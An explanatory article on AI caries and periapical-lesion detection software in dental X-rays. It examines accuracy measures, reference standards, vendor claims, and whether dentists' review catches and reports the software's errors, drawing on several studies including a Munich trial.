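# Can clinicians' feedback detect errors in automated diagnosis? The evidence from dental imaging

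## How dental imaging software works and how a dentist can correct it

Dental imaging software analyses X-rays of the teeth and jaws for signs of disease. The dentist takes the image as usual, and within seconds the software outlines suspected decay, bone loss or infection in colour on the screen. The dentist can accept a mark, ignore it, or look for something the software missed. In its policy statement *Artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2024), the FDI World Dental Federation tells dentists to treat such products as assistance systems and leaves responsibility for every diagnosis with the dentist.

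This arrangement is based on the belief that dentists catch the software's errors. People often also believe that the errors dentists catch are reported to the company and used to improve the product. Either belief could be true without the other. Testing them requires some basic knowledge of the images, the software and the usual measures of accuracy.

### The diseases and the images

In caries, or tooth decay, bacteria on the surface of a tooth produce acid that dissolves the mineral in its hard tissues. The decay starts in the enamel, the outer shell, and can spread into the softer dentin underneath. Decayed tissue absorbs less of the X-ray beam than healthy tissue, so it shows up as a dark patch. A periapical radiolucency is a dark patch in the bone around the tip of a root, and it usually means that infection inside the tooth has spread.

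A bitewing is an X-ray of the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth on one side of the mouth. It shows the surfaces where neighbouring teeth touch, which a dentist can hardly inspect by eye. A periapical image shows a few teeth down to the tips of their roots. A panoramic image shows both jaws, but neighbouring teeth overlap in it. Cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT) produces a three-dimensional scan that the dentist can view slice by slice.

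### From labelled X-rays to a mark on the screen

The software learns to find decay from examples, not from a programmed description. Developers collect X-rays on which dentists have already outlined the decay, and they train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, to reproduce those outlines. In each round of training, the network draws its own outlines, and the training procedure measures how far they are from the dentists' and adjusts the settings to shrink the gap. Alsolamy, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection, Localization, and Severity Assessment of Proximal Dental Caries*, did this with 1,354 bitewing X-rays from a university hospital in Saudi Arabia. Two experts outlined every patch of decay between the teeth, and a third dentist settled their disagreements. The team trained the network on 1,084 of the images, used 135 to tune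 the process and held back the other 135 for a final test.

A commercial product uses the same idea but adds more steps. The US device regulator, the FDA (2023), published a summary of Overjet Caries Assist when it cleared a new version for sale. The software first resizes the X-ray and checks that it is a bitewing or a periapical image, the only types it processes. One module then finds and numbers each tooth, while three networks together outline suspected decay. Finally, the software assigns each outline to the tooth it overlaps and draws it on the image.

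This kind of network gives each candidate a score, and the software shows only the candidates that score above a threshold people have chosen. Lowering the threshold finds more decay but also marks more healthy teeth, and raising it has the opposite effect. Alsolamy and colleagues saw this trade-off when they compared thresholds of 0.001, 0.25 and 0.5. They chose 0.25, at which about 84% of the marks were right and the network found about 86% of the decay. Their collection left out X-rays with no decay, so the share of false marks in an ordinary clinic could well be higher.

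Products differ greatly in the score at which they mark a tooth as decayed. Augustín and Siebert (2026), in *AI-Augmented Digital Diagnostics in Minimally Invasive Dentistry*, describe a patient in Slovakia whose X-ray they ran through a program called ClinicalAID. One tooth scored 24%, and the program marked it as decayed because its threshold is 7%. Diagnocat, a competing product, uses 50% by default. These thresholds can't be compared directly because the products' scores are not on a common scale, and Augustín and Siebert warn that ClinicalAID's scores are not calibrated probabilities of disease. But in both products, whether a dentist sees a mark depends on where someone set the threshold, and so on whether they were more willing to miss decay or to mark healthy teeth.

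Missed lesions and false marks can both harm patients. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation* (2026), a review of software for CBCT scans, gives the example of infection at the root tip. Missing a small lesion delays treatment, while a false mark on a tooth that already has a root filling may lead to a needless second root treatment or to surgery.

### Counting the errors

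Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues (2026) tested Diagnocat at its default threshold on 100 bitewings from a university clinic in Cyprus (*Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs*). Two experts judged 1,540 tooth surfaces, and the team compared the software's marks with the verdicts the experts agreed on.

| | Experts: decay | Experts: no decay | Total |
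|---|---|---|---|
| Software marked the surface | 141 | 77 | 218 |
| Software left it unmarked | 52 | 1,270 | 1,322 |
| Total | 193 | 1,347 | 1,540 |

The 77 healthy surfaces that the software marked are false positives, and the 52 diseased surfaces that it left unmarked are false negatives, or misses. Sensitivity is the share of diseased surfaces that the software marks, here 141 of 193 (73.1%). Specificity is the share of healthy surfaces that it leaves unmarked, here 1,270 of 1,347 (94.3%). Positive predictive value is the share of marked surfaces that are diseased, here 141 of 218 (64.7%).

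More than a third of the marks were therefore false, even though the software correctly left 94% of the healthy surfaces unmarked. Healthy surfaces outnumbered decayed ones by seven to one, so even a small error rate among them produced many false marks. The proportion of false marks rises as decay becomes rarer. If only one surface in twenty had decay, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 40%. A dentist who knows only that a product has high specificity knows little about how far to trust its marks.

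Average figures need similar care. *Examining the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting dental caries* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports a pooled sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, but it also cautions that results from panoramic images, in which teeth overlap, do not combine well with results from bitewings.

All these measures also depend on the reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct. In the Cyprus test it was expert opinion on the same X-rays that the software processed, and the two experts had disagreed about 62 surfaces before they conferred. Nobody opened the teeth to check, so some of the 77 false positives may have been real decay, and some of the 52 misses may have been harmless shadows. Experts can differ by much more than that. In *Automatic caries detection in bitewing radiographs* (Tichý, Kunt and colleagues,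 2024), four experts examined the same 100 bitewings and marked between 241 and 425 lesions each. The problem affects training too, because a network that learns from one dentist's outlines will tend to reproduce that dentist's habits. The American Dental Association has responded with a national standard, described in its *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, for annotating the X-rays that developers use to validate such software.

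### Protecting the patient and informing the maker

In clinician review, a dentist checks the software's output before it affects a patient's care. For example, a dentist who deletes a false mark and leaves the tooth alone protects the patient from unnecessary treatment. The viewer in Overjet's product supports this review because, according to the FDA summary, it lets the dentist filter, hide, create and edit the marks.

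Correcting a mark may not change the software. Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested a locked version of Diagnocat, meaning its settings were fixed before the study began. If a dentist deletes a false mark made by a locked product, the product will make the same mistake on similar teeth, in that clinic and in every other. Only the maker can change this, and it must first learn of the error from user feedback that leaves the clinic, such as accepted and rejected marks, edits, comments or incident reports. The FDA summary lists the editing tools but has no information on whether Overjet receives the edits. A company may well collect this feedback, but offering editing tools is not evidence that it does.

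If a dentist fills a healthy tooth because the software wrongly marked it, then realises the mistake and reports it, the report comes too late to protect that patient but may still protect later ones.

### The four steps from an error to a correction

For an error in a clinic to change the product, someone has to notice it, record it, adjudicate it and act on it.

The dentist has to notice the software's error, and whether they do depends heavily on the kind of error. A useful record of the correction includes the image, the software's output, the dentist's own finding and preferably a reason. A deletion alone doesn't show why the dentist removed the mark. The mark might have been wrong, but the dentist might equally have known about the decay already or wanted a cleaner picture to show the patient.

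Adjudication is necessary because a disagreement shows only that the dentist and the software differ. Someone has to find out who was right by taking a better scan, asking independent experts or opening the tooth. In the Slovak case, the dentist opened one of the marked teeth and found softened dentin well below the enamel, which settled the question for that tooth. The question stayed open for the tooth that scored 24%, which the dentist treated with fluoride and planned to monitor. Dentists don't drill into a tooth just to check software. A second opinion will often fail to settle the question too, because experts differ so much on the same X-rays.

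The software's maker is responsible for acting on dentists' feedback. It could retrain the network, adjust the threshold, or warn users about a type of image on which the software performs badly.

As an invented example of how the steps combine, suppose a product makes 1,000 errors in a year. Dentists notice 40% of them and record 25% of those they notice. Someone adjudicates half of the recorded errors, and the maker acts on 40% of the adjudicated ones.

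1,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 20

With these made-up rates, 98% of the errors never lead to a correction, even though no single rate looks disastrous. Because the rates multiply, a very low rate at one step cannot be offset by high rates at the others. For example, an excellent reporting form doesn't help correct errors that nobody notices.

Twenty reports might still be enough, because a maker can repair a fault without a report of every error. If several of the twenty concern dark areas beside implants, they could expose a weakness that causes hundreds of other false marks. Whether the reported errors resemble the unreported ones matters more than the number of reports, and there is good reason to expect that they won't.

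### Why a miss is harder to correct than a false mark

The dentist can see a false positive on the screen and either ignore it or reject it with one action, which the software could log. If the software misses decay, the dentist has to find it without help and then take the trouble to draw it in. If the dentist overlooks it too, there is no disagreement to record. The software's maker could therefore learn a great deal about false positives from a log of rejected marks, but nothing about misses.

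Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, suggest that clinicians are reassured when the software raises no alert, and more so as they come to trust it. If the patient does have the disease, the record shows that the clinician missed it but not that software played a part. This proposal is theoretical, and they did not measure the effect. They also argue that making clinicians commit to their own judgement first, a known remedy for over-reliance on alerts, cannot help here because there is no alert to trigger it. That seems too strong, because a dentist who reads every X-ray before switching on the software's marks has also examined the areas it left unmarked.

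According to the FDA summary, Overjet also trained its product not to mark decay where teeth overlap significantly, because false positives are likely there. The dentist therefore cannot tell whether an unmarked surface in those places is healthy or has decay that the software was trained not to mark. Most of the remaining misses are early decay. *Performance evaluation of AI-based caries detection technology and its educational training module* (Caldwell, Parekh and colleagues, 2026), which has an Overjet employee among its authors, reports a sensitivity of 91% for decay that had reached the dentin and 69% for decay still in the enamel. Dentists also find early enamel decay hardest to see, so they are likely to miss the same decay as the software.

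Evidence from other fields of medicine shows that this asymmetry is only a tendency. Clinicians often leave visible errors uncorrected. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second radiologist to read each mammogram corrected 63% of the software's false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. Clinicians also catch some of the abnormalities that software misses. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) lists 76 software errors that at least five radiologists overrode correctly, and 52 of them were fractures that the software had missed. That count includes only errors that most readers spotted, so it doesn't show how many misses they overlooked.

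### Why the profession relies on the dentist's check

One reason to have clinicians review the software's output is that they have information about the patient, while the software has only an image. In the Slovak case, ClinicalAID gave two neighbouring teeth scores of 99% and 98%. The patient, who was 19, felt brief pain from cold and sweet food beside the first tooth, and the decay there appeared to reach the dentin, so the dentist filled it. In the other tooth, the decay seemed to stop in the enamel, and the dentist treated it with fluoride varnish. Augustín and Siebert ran the software only after the dentist had made this plan, but the dentist clearly could not have distinguished the teeth by their scores. Eleven dental providers in Minnesota who used X-ray software similarly told researchers from the CareQuest Institute and a local dental group that it could not replace the work of weighing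 X-rays, clinical findings and the patient's needs together.

Official positions follow this reasoning. The FDA cleared Overjet's product on the condition that it does not replace a complete review by a dentist, who can take the patient's history and examination into account. Overjet (2025) calls its software decision support and expects the clinician to confirm every finding. In the United States, the Academy of General Dentistry's policy is that AI should never replace the practitioner in clinical decisions (AGD, *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, 2024).

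Dentists are also legally responsible for the treatment they give, for which they must hold a licence and obtain the patient's consent. *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in dental practice*, the British Dental Association's general guidance on AI tools, warns dentists that they, not the AI provider, are accountable for bad advice. This gives a dentist a strong motive to check the software's mark before treating the patient, but much less motive to report the mark to the manufacturer afterwards.

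Because the positive predictive value is around 65%, some check is plainly better than treating every marked tooth, but it is less certain how good a check the dentist provides. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, Rattan (2025), an adviser to Dental Protection, which supports dentists in legal disputes, defends human oversight for now because software lacks transparency and cannot understand a patient's values. But he doubts that people are as reliable as the arrangement assumes, because dentists get tired, work under commercial pressure and have the same biases as everyone else. The FDI asks dentists to guard against one of these biases, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence.

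In Overjet's own reader study, reported in the FDA summary, fourteen dentists found 64.6% of the decayed surfaces on bitewings without the software and 78.5% with it, while their specificity fell slightly, from 99.0% to 98.6%. The published results do not separate out the images on which the software was wrong, so they do not show how often the dentists corrected it.

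## What a stated accuracy figure measures: a London model tested against dentists

Published accuracy figures for diagnostic software often come with a dentist's score on the same images. Rathod, Dean and Sproat (2025), who work at two London hospital trusts, made this comparison in *The effectiveness of a novel artificial intelligence (AI) model in detecting oral and dental diseases*. Their model reads photographs of the mouth, not X-rays. They hope patients will send in pictures from their phones, which would help an overstretched National Health Service decide who needs to be seen.

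The model looks for caries, gingivitis (inflamed gums), plaque (the film of bacteria on the teeth) and calculus (plaque that has hardened). On 90 photographs it scored 81.11%. Fifty-one dentists averaged 82.09% on the same photographs, and their answers matched the model's 81.02% of the time. The test does not support Rathod and colleagues' conclusion that the model is comparable to dental clinicians, mainly because of how the researchers chose the photographs.

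### The photographs that the test left out

The team trained the model on about 5,000 images from public collections, on which 50 clinicians had drawn boxes around every sign of disease. For the test, the team gathered 200 more images from open sources. Ten dentists, from general practitioners to specialists, annotated these independently, and the team kept only the 90 images that all ten had annotated identically.

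More than half of the images therefore dropped out because at least one dentist in ten read them differently. Rathod and colleagues don't describe the discarded images, but dentists are most likely to disagree about faint decay, slightly red gums and badly lit pictures. The model scored 81% on photographs with a clear answer. Patients would send in unclear ones too, and the test doesn't show whether the model would get 75% or 40% of those right.

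The filter has a reasonable purpose, since a model can't be scored without an agreed answer. But researchers can settle disagreements instead of discarding them. In the Cyprus test of Diagnocat, Giannakopoulos and colleagues had their two experts discuss the 62 surfaces on which the experts had disagreed. These were only 4% of all surfaces but included 39 of the 193 that the experts finally counted as decayed. The London rule would have removed a fifth of the decayed surfaces from that test, even though only two readers had to agree instead of ten.

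The 51 dentists' score of 82% is surprisingly low given how often the panel agreed. All ten panel members gave the same answer on 45% of the images. If all the images were equally hard, each of the other nine dentists would have to match the first with a probability of about 91.5% (the ninth root of 0.45). If some were harder than others, the images the panel agreed on would mostly be the easier ones, and the expected score would be higher still. So the 51 dentists should have scored above 90% if they had resembled the panel and done the same task. Perhaps their online form produced different answers from the panel's annotations, or perhaps the panel was more skilled. The gap makes 82% a doubtful benchmark for the model, and the paper does not discuss it.

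### What the significance test can show

Rathod and colleagues used a t-test to check whether differences in average scores could easily be due to chance. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. Their two comparisons gave p-values of 0.63 and 0.79, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They took this as support for the hypothesis that the model and the dentists give the same answers on average.

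A high p-value doesn't support the hypothesis that a dentist and a program are equally accurate. It means only that the data don't rule out equality, and a small test often can't rule it out even when the difference is large. Suppose the dentist reads 9 of 10 images correctly and the program reads 6 of 10 correctly. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.30, but that doesn't show they are equally accurate.

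A score of 81.11% corresponds to 73 of 90 images. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true scores reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 72% to 88%. If the dentists' true average is 82%, the model could be anywhere from about ten points worse to six points better. To show equality, researchers would decide beforehand how big a difference they could tolerate, say five points, and then test enough images to fit the whole interval inside that margin. Rathod and colleagues judged their sample sufficient without a formal power calculation, the usual way of working out how many readers or images a study needs.

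It is also unclear which scores the t-test compared. The paper gives a mean of 81.55% for the first comparison, which is the midpoint between the dentists' score and the rate at which they matched the model. The midpoint between the dentists' score and the model's would be 81.60%. The t-test may therefore not have used the model's accuracy.

### Which errors the model made

The model's most common miss was gingivitis (8.89%), and its most common false alarm was caries (6.25%). It less often missed caries (2.22%) or wrongly reported gingivitis (2.44%). The two miss rates correspond to 8 and 2 of the 90 images, but 6.25% of 90 is not a whole number. The percentages must have different denominators, so a reader can't add them or convert them into sensitivity and positive predictive value. Rathod and colleagues leave those measures to future evaluations.

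The model's errors have several plausible causes. Inflamed gums vary widely in colour, poor lighting changes the colour further, and natural pigmentation can also cause errors. Dark gaps between teeth, stained grooves and shadows all resemble decay. A dentist can often tell them apart from decay by considering where the dark area is in the mouth.

If patients did send in photographs, a false alarm for caries would bring the patient to a dentist, who could look at the tooth and find nothing wrong. But a patient whose gingivitis the model missed might not get an appointment, and then no dentist would correct the error. A model that instead missed caries and raised false alarms for gingivitis could have the same overall score of 81%.

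### Agreement without correctness

The 81.02% match rate measures agreement, so it doesn't by itself confirm that the model is correct. In each of two invented clinics, a dentist and a program examine the same 100 photographs, answer yes or no to whether each one shows decay, and agree on 81.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreements | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80 | 1 | 81 | 19 |
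| Clinic B | 50 | 31 | 81 | 19 |

In clinic B, the dentist and the program make the same mistake about 31 patients. Yet both clinics would record 81 agreements and 19 disagreements, so only someone who knew the correct diagnoses could tell the clinics apart.

Now suppose someone does know the correct answers, and that the dentist is right on 82 of 100 photographs and the program on 81, close to the London scores. If they agree on 81, both must be right on 72 and both wrong on 9. The dentist alone is right on 10, and the program alone on 9. The dentist therefore disagrees with the program on 10 of its 19 errors. The dentist makes the same mistake on the other 9, so nobody corrects or reports them.

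The London photographs could show any of four conditions, so two wrong answers could differ and this arithmetic doesn't apply exactly. But the scores still suggest that the dentists' and the model's errors overlapped, and such overlap weakens clinician review. If they had erred independently, both would have been right about 67% of the time and both wrong about 3% of the time, so they could have agreed on 70% at most, but they agreed on 81%. Copying can't explain this, because the dentists were a comparison group and did not use the model. The same photographs were probably hard for both, and the model had also learned from clinicians' boxes.

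### How the counting rule changes the figure

The figures for Diagnocat are more informative because Giannakopoulos and colleagues published the counts behind them. About a third of the software's marks were wrong by the experts' standard, yet its overall accuracy was 91.6%, since it agreed with the experts on 1,411 of 1,540 surfaces. That is only about four percentage points above the 87.5% that a program would score by never marking anything, since 1,347 of the surfaces were healthy.

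The result also depends on what counts as a correct mark. When the team required the software to identify the depth of the decay as well, its positive predictive value fell from 65% to 42% for enamel and 39% for dentin. Part of this drop is probably an artefact. The software's enamel and dentin marks add up to 347, but it marked only 218 surfaces, so 129 surfaces must have had both. The experts assigned each decayed surface a single depth, so if the software outlined a deep lesion through both layers, its dentin mark would count as correct and its enamel mark as false.

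Scores per tooth and per patient can differ just as sharply. Kazimierczak, Sultani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Detection of Dental Features on CBCT*, ran Diagnocat on the three-dimensional scans of 147 patients. They tested how well it detected missing teeth and existing dental work, such as fillings and crowns, which are easier to recognise than early disease. Accuracy per tooth exceeded 99% for most features, yet 26 patients (18%) had at least one error in their whole-mouth report. The per-patient figure is more useful to a dentist deciding whether a report needs checking.

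### From a dentist's label to the tooth itself

The FDA's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests defines accuracy as the extent to which a test's results agree with a reference standard. It treats comparison with any other method separately, and the performance measures a maker may put on the label depend on what the test was compared with.

One dentist's label is the weakest standard in common use. A panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but its result depends on how it settles disagreements. The London team required unanimity, and the Cyprus experts talked until they agreed. Overjet had an oral radiologist decide where its three dentists differed. According to Innolitics, a website that republishes FDA filings, Pearl, another American maker, accepted a finding if at least three of four experts had marked it. Under Pearl's rule, decay that only two experts marked is treated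 as absent, and if the software marks it, that counts as a false positive.

A panel has only the information in the image, however its members vote. A different kind of scan can show disease that isn't visible in the first image. The best standard is direct examination of the tooth. A dentist can open the tooth and inspect it, or a laboratory can cut it up and examine it after an extraction, using a method called histology.

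Boldt, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Developing the Benchmark*, used histology to measure how much decay people miss on X-rays. They mounted extracted human teeth to imitate a patient's bite and X-rayed 153 of these arrangements from seven angles. Then they cut and ground the decayed teeth until the deepest part of the decay was visible. Thirty examiners, ten of them students, read the X-rays and found 56.5% of the decay, with a specificity of 95.6%. They did best on decay close to the pulp, the soft tissue inside the tooth, and much worse on decay still in the enamel. Experienced dentists did no better than students. The team had also drilled artificial holes in some healthy teeth, and the examiners mistook these for decay in 159 of 350 cases.

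This experiment also has limits. It used extracted teeth in a holder rather than teeth in patients' mouths, and the examiners worked alone, whereas a panel might find more. The team cut up only the teeth it believed to be decayed. Two dentists had judged the others healthy by eye, probe and X-ray, so specificity was measured against a weaker standard than sensitivity.

Even so, misses on this scale would badly distort a test based on dentists' labels. Suppose 100 surfaces are decayed and the dentists label 57 of them. Software that finds 90% of the labelled surfaces finds 51, and its maker can report a sensitivity of 90%. If the software finds none of the other 43, its true sensitivity is 51%. If it finds some of them, the test counts each one as a false positive, so better software can appear to raise more false alarms.

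### The makers' figures and their evidence

Mohanam (2025), Overjet's head of product, writes in *How Accurate Is Dental AI in Detecting Dental Pathologies?* that systems like Overjet's have an "FDA-validated" sensitivity above 90%. The page, updated in September 2026, also describes the validation as independent. But the FDA's 2023 summary of Overjet Caries Assist reports a sensitivity of 76.6% on bitewings and 79.4% on periapical images, and only 60.9% for decay beside an existing filling on bitewings. Overjet ran these tests itself, following FDA guidance, and the agency reviewed the submission. For this product, the sensitivity claim is wrong and "independent" is an exaggeration, although the specificity, at 99.1% on bitewings, exceeds 90%.

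A newer Overjet product reaches the advertised sensitivity. The FDA's database, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), lists its clearance in August 2026. A copy of the clearance summary, Innolitics' *Overjet Multi-Image Caries and Charting Assist* (2026), gives a sensitivity of 95.8% and a specificity of 91.3%. The software analyses all of a patient's X-rays together and evaluates its findings by tooth, whereas the 2023 test counted surfaces on single images.

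That change could account for much of the difference. Suppose the same decay appears on two X-rays, and the older software has a 76.6% chance of marking it on each. If the two chances were independent, the software would mark the decay at least once in 94.5% of cases. False marks accumulate in the same way. If a healthy tooth shows nine surfaces across several images, and each has a 0.9% chance of a false mark, the tooth would have no false marks only 92% of the time. Real errors on the same tooth are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect. The newer software may well be better, but the two pairs of figures can't show whether it is.

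Another of the company's claims is accurate but selective. In a sheet on its FDA clearances, Overjet states that dentists missed 40% fewer areas of decay with Caries Assist. In the reader study, the share of decayed bitewing surfaces that dentists missed fell from 35.4% to 21.5%, a relative drop of 39%, so they found about 14 more of every 100 decayed surfaces. The sheet's entry for the product doesn't mention that the share of healthy surfaces they wrongly marked also rose, from 1.0% to 1.4%, a relative increase of about 40%.

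Pearl reported false positives per image, which are easier for a dentist to picture than a specificity. According to Innolitics' *Second Opinion* (2022), the sensitivity of Pearl's software ranged from 76.4% to 89.8%, with between 0.46 and 4.85 false positives per image. Pearl tried two rules for how far the software's box had to overlap the experts' box to count as correct. At the upper end of the false-positive range, a dentist would have to reject almost five wrong marks per X-ray on average.

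Outsiders have had trouble checking such figures. The review *Concerns regarding deployment of AI-based applications in dentistry* (2025) covered 44 studies. Of these, 26 were retrospective and only one was prospective, meaning it followed patients forward in time. The reviewers also asked companies about evaluating their products. One replied, but its trial version was too limited to assess.

### The case for consensus labels

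Makers can defend their reliance on panels of dentists. Histology requires extracting the tooth, and Boldt and colleagues accept that it is neither practical nor ethical in living patients. Extra scans expose patients to more radiation, and Giannakopoulos and colleagues warn against using CBCT routinely to diagnose caries. Panels can also label far more images. Boldt and colleagues had 68 decayed surfaces, all X-rayed on one machine, while Overjet's 2023 test covered 27,920 bitewing and 16,254 periapical surfaces and used sensors from nine manufacturers. The software is also meant to help dentists read X-rays, so it seems fair to judge it by what careful dentists can see on them.

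This is a good defence of the claim that Overjet's 2023 software found about 77% of the decay its panel identified on bitewings, but not of the claim that the software finds 77% of all decay. A consensus test also cannot show how well clinician review protects patients, because it counts only the errors that a panel can recognise on the image. If the software and the panel both miss the same decay, the test records a correct answer.

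Makers could do more testing against histology without extracting any teeth, because one set of X-rays with matching histology can be used to test many products. Boldt and colleagues built their set for that purpose. They cite earlier studies that found no significant difference between extracted teeth and living patients in how accurately dentists detect this kind of decay but, as in the London study, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality. In living patients, the closest practical substitute for histology is a better scan that the patient needed anyway, which researchers can compare with the ordinary X-ray.

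## Errors that dentists cannot see on the image: the Munich trial

*Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (Pul, Tichy and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run from Munich's university hospital. The trial made this kind of comparison while testing whether software helps dentists. Thirty dentists searched 50 panoramic X-rays for dark patches at the tips of the roots. Every patient also had a CBCT scan within a week of the X-ray. The scans showed which teeth had a lesion, so the researchers could count the lesions that dentists missed even with the software's help.

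With the software, the dentists wrongly marked fewer than half as many healthy teeth as without it, but they missed more than half of the lesions either way.

### How the trial worked

The X-rays showed 1,251 teeth, of which 106 had a lesion on the scan. Pul and colleagues divided the X-rays into ten blocks of five. For each block, each dentist drew a slip from a sealed envelope to determine whether they would use dentalXrai Pro, a commercial program that highlights suspected lesions in colour. Each dentist read every X-ray once, about half of them with the software. For each tooth, they recorded whether it had a lesion, how confident they were and what they would do next. They could choose to do nothing, order further tests such as a CBCT scan, or start a root canal or other invasive treatment.

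Half of the dentists worked in Germany and half in Turkey, and their experience ranged from 3 to 23 years. One of the paper's four authors co-founded the company behind dentalXrai Pro, though the paper states that the work was independent of the company.

### Why a scan shows lesions that an X-ray hides

A panoramic X-ray is a flat image, so each point on it reflects everything the beam passed through. The jaw has a dense outer shell, called cortical bone, around a spongy interior. A small lesion in the interior removes only a little of the mineral in the beam's path, so the image barely changes. The spine, the sinuses and neighbouring roots can also overlap the lesion. A CBCT scanner instead takes many images as it turns around the head, and a computer uses them to calculate the density at each point. The dentist can then look at a thin slice through the root tip, without the bone in front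 of or behind it.

Ketabi, Ketabi and colleagues (2022) compared panoramic images with CBCT scans in 343 patients who had had both (*Are apical lesions visible more often in CBCT than in panoramic radiographs?*). The scans showed lesions at 115 lower teeth, 38 of which looked normal on the panoramic image. In one patient, a lower premolar with no visible lesion on the panoramic image had an obvious one on a scan taken five days later. The panoramic images never showed a lesion that was absent from the scan.

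Small lesions are the hardest to see. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) describe a simulation that placed artificial lesions of known size in the spongy bone. Ordinary X-rays did not show lesions smaller than 1 mm at an incisor, 2 mm at a premolar or 3 mm at a molar. Ketabi and colleagues found that the thickness of the cortical bone had no significant effect, although dentists often blame thick cortical bone as well.

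The main advantage of CBCT for testing software is that it is an independent reference standard, by which Alkhattab and Bokhary mean that the experts who set the correct answers did not rely on the image under test. The scan can therefore reveal something that both the software and a panel reading the same X-ray would miss.

CBCT still makes errors. In a study of human cadavers that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, CBCT detected 89% of the lesions that a laboratory confirmed in the tissue, compared with 27% for a single digital X-ray of the tooth. CBCT is less accurate for teeth that have a root filling. The two experts who read the Munich scans disagreed on about one reading in ten before they conferred, so the count of 106 lesions depends partly on how they settled those cases.

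### Fewer false alarms

| Dentists | Lesions found without software | Lesions found with software | Healthy teeth marked without software | Healthy teeth marked with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 46.0% | 45.8% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 17 junior (up to 10 years) | 44.0% | 49.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 6 intermediate (11–15 years) | 46.9% | 42.6% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 7 senior (over 15 years) | 50.8% | 41.4% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

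With the software, false alarms fell from 746 to 345, or from about one per X-ray to one for every two X-rays. Positive predictive value rose from 48.7% to 68.6%. Lesions were more common in these patients than in the general population, where about 5% of teeth have one. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 36% without the software and 55% with it.

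The dentists marked fewer teeth with the software (1,095) than without it (1,450). If they had only become more cautious, they would probably have missed more real lesions as well as raising fewer false alarms. As a group they did not miss more, so the software seems to have helped them tell healthy teeth from diseased ones. This could spare patients needless scans and root canals.

Although the software was designed to point out lesions, it mainly reduced false alarms. Pul and colleagues suggest that it drew dentists' attention to the most suspicious areas and discouraged them from reading too much into ambiguous ones, but they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, dentists were reassured when the software left a tooth unmarked, which would also be harmful whenever that tooth had a lesion.

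The results for senior dentists fit this concern. With the software, the share of lesions they found fell by more than nine percentage points, while the share juniors found rose by five. The average stayed at 46% even though these two groups changed in opposite directions. There were only seven senior dentists, and Pul and colleagues warn that the experience groups were too small for firm conclusions.

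Dentists' treatment choices were slightly more conservative with the software. They chose to wait in 23.0% of cases with it and 20.7% without it, and they chose invasive treatment in 26.8% with it and 29.0% without it. The evidence for this shift is weak, because the main text reports it as not statistically significant (p-values of 0.265 and 0.062), although one table gives a p-value just under 0.05. Waiting is also the wrong choice for some of the patients whose lesions the dentist missed.

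### What dentists could have reported

The counts in the paper's table give sensitivities of 47.3% without the software and 46.8% with it, slightly higher than the 46.0% and 45.8% in the text. The counts add up to 180 fewer tooth readings than the text reports, which may explain the difference. By both sets of figures, dentists missed more than half of the lesions with or without the software.

A dentist cannot report a lesion that both they and the software missed. If the software marks a lesion and the dentist wrongly rejects the mark, the maker receives a correct mark labelled as a false alarm. In either case, the dentists' responses alone could not have shown that they had missed a lesion.

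The trial can't show how often each of these happened. Pul and colleagues did not score the software by itself on the 50 X-rays, and they did not report whether dentists followed its wrong marks. Dentists could also switch between a standard and a high-sensitivity mode, so two dentists may have seen different marks on the same X-ray.

One dentist may have found a lesion that another missed, so a sensitivity of 46% doesn't mean that 54% of the lesions were invisible to everyone. The paper doesn't report how many of the 106 lesions all 30 dentists missed. Senior dentists found more lesions without the software than with it, so some of the lesions they missed with it were probably visible.

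### Why published sensitivities are so much higher

When introducing their trial, Pul and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 0.94 for software that detects these lesions. The figure comes from an earlier review by two of them, *Artificial intelligence for detecting periapical radiolucencies* (2024). Pul and Schwendicke included 24 studies in that review but could pool only four, two on CBCT scans and two on periapical X-rays. None of the four used panoramic images, and all compared the software with experts' labels on the same kind of image.

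The Munich paper cites a sensitivity of 0.65 for dentalXrai Pro. According to Pul and Schwendicke's review, this figure comes from a 2019 study that scored a model against the majority vote of six dentists looking at the same panoramic X-rays. It therefore measures agreement with dentists and doesn't show how many of the 106 Munich lesions the current software would mark. It also isn't directly comparable to the 46% in the trial, which measures how dentists, some of whom had the software's help, scored against CBCT.

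Alkhattab and Bokhary found the same problem throughout the field. In 34 of the 44 studies they examined, the reference standard was either a reading of the same image or impossible to determine. They offer a formula for what a reported sensitivity would mean if the software simply imitated its human labellers:

true sensitivity = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Here *s* is the software's sensitivity against the human labels, *f* is its false positive rate against them, and *h* is the share of real lesions that the labellers found. The first term covers lesions that the labellers found and the software marked. The second covers lesions that the labellers missed but the software marked, at the same rate as it marks healthy teeth.

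The pooled studies reported a sensitivity of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.04. If the labellers found 46% of lesions, as the Munich dentists did, the formula gives 0.94 × 0.46 + 0.04 × 0.54, or about 0.45, so software with a published sensitivity of 94% could find fewer than half of the lesions. This is only an illustration, because a panel may find more lesions than a single dentist does, and some software may detect lesions that its labellers missed. Alkhattab and Bokhary warn against using the formula to correct published figures.

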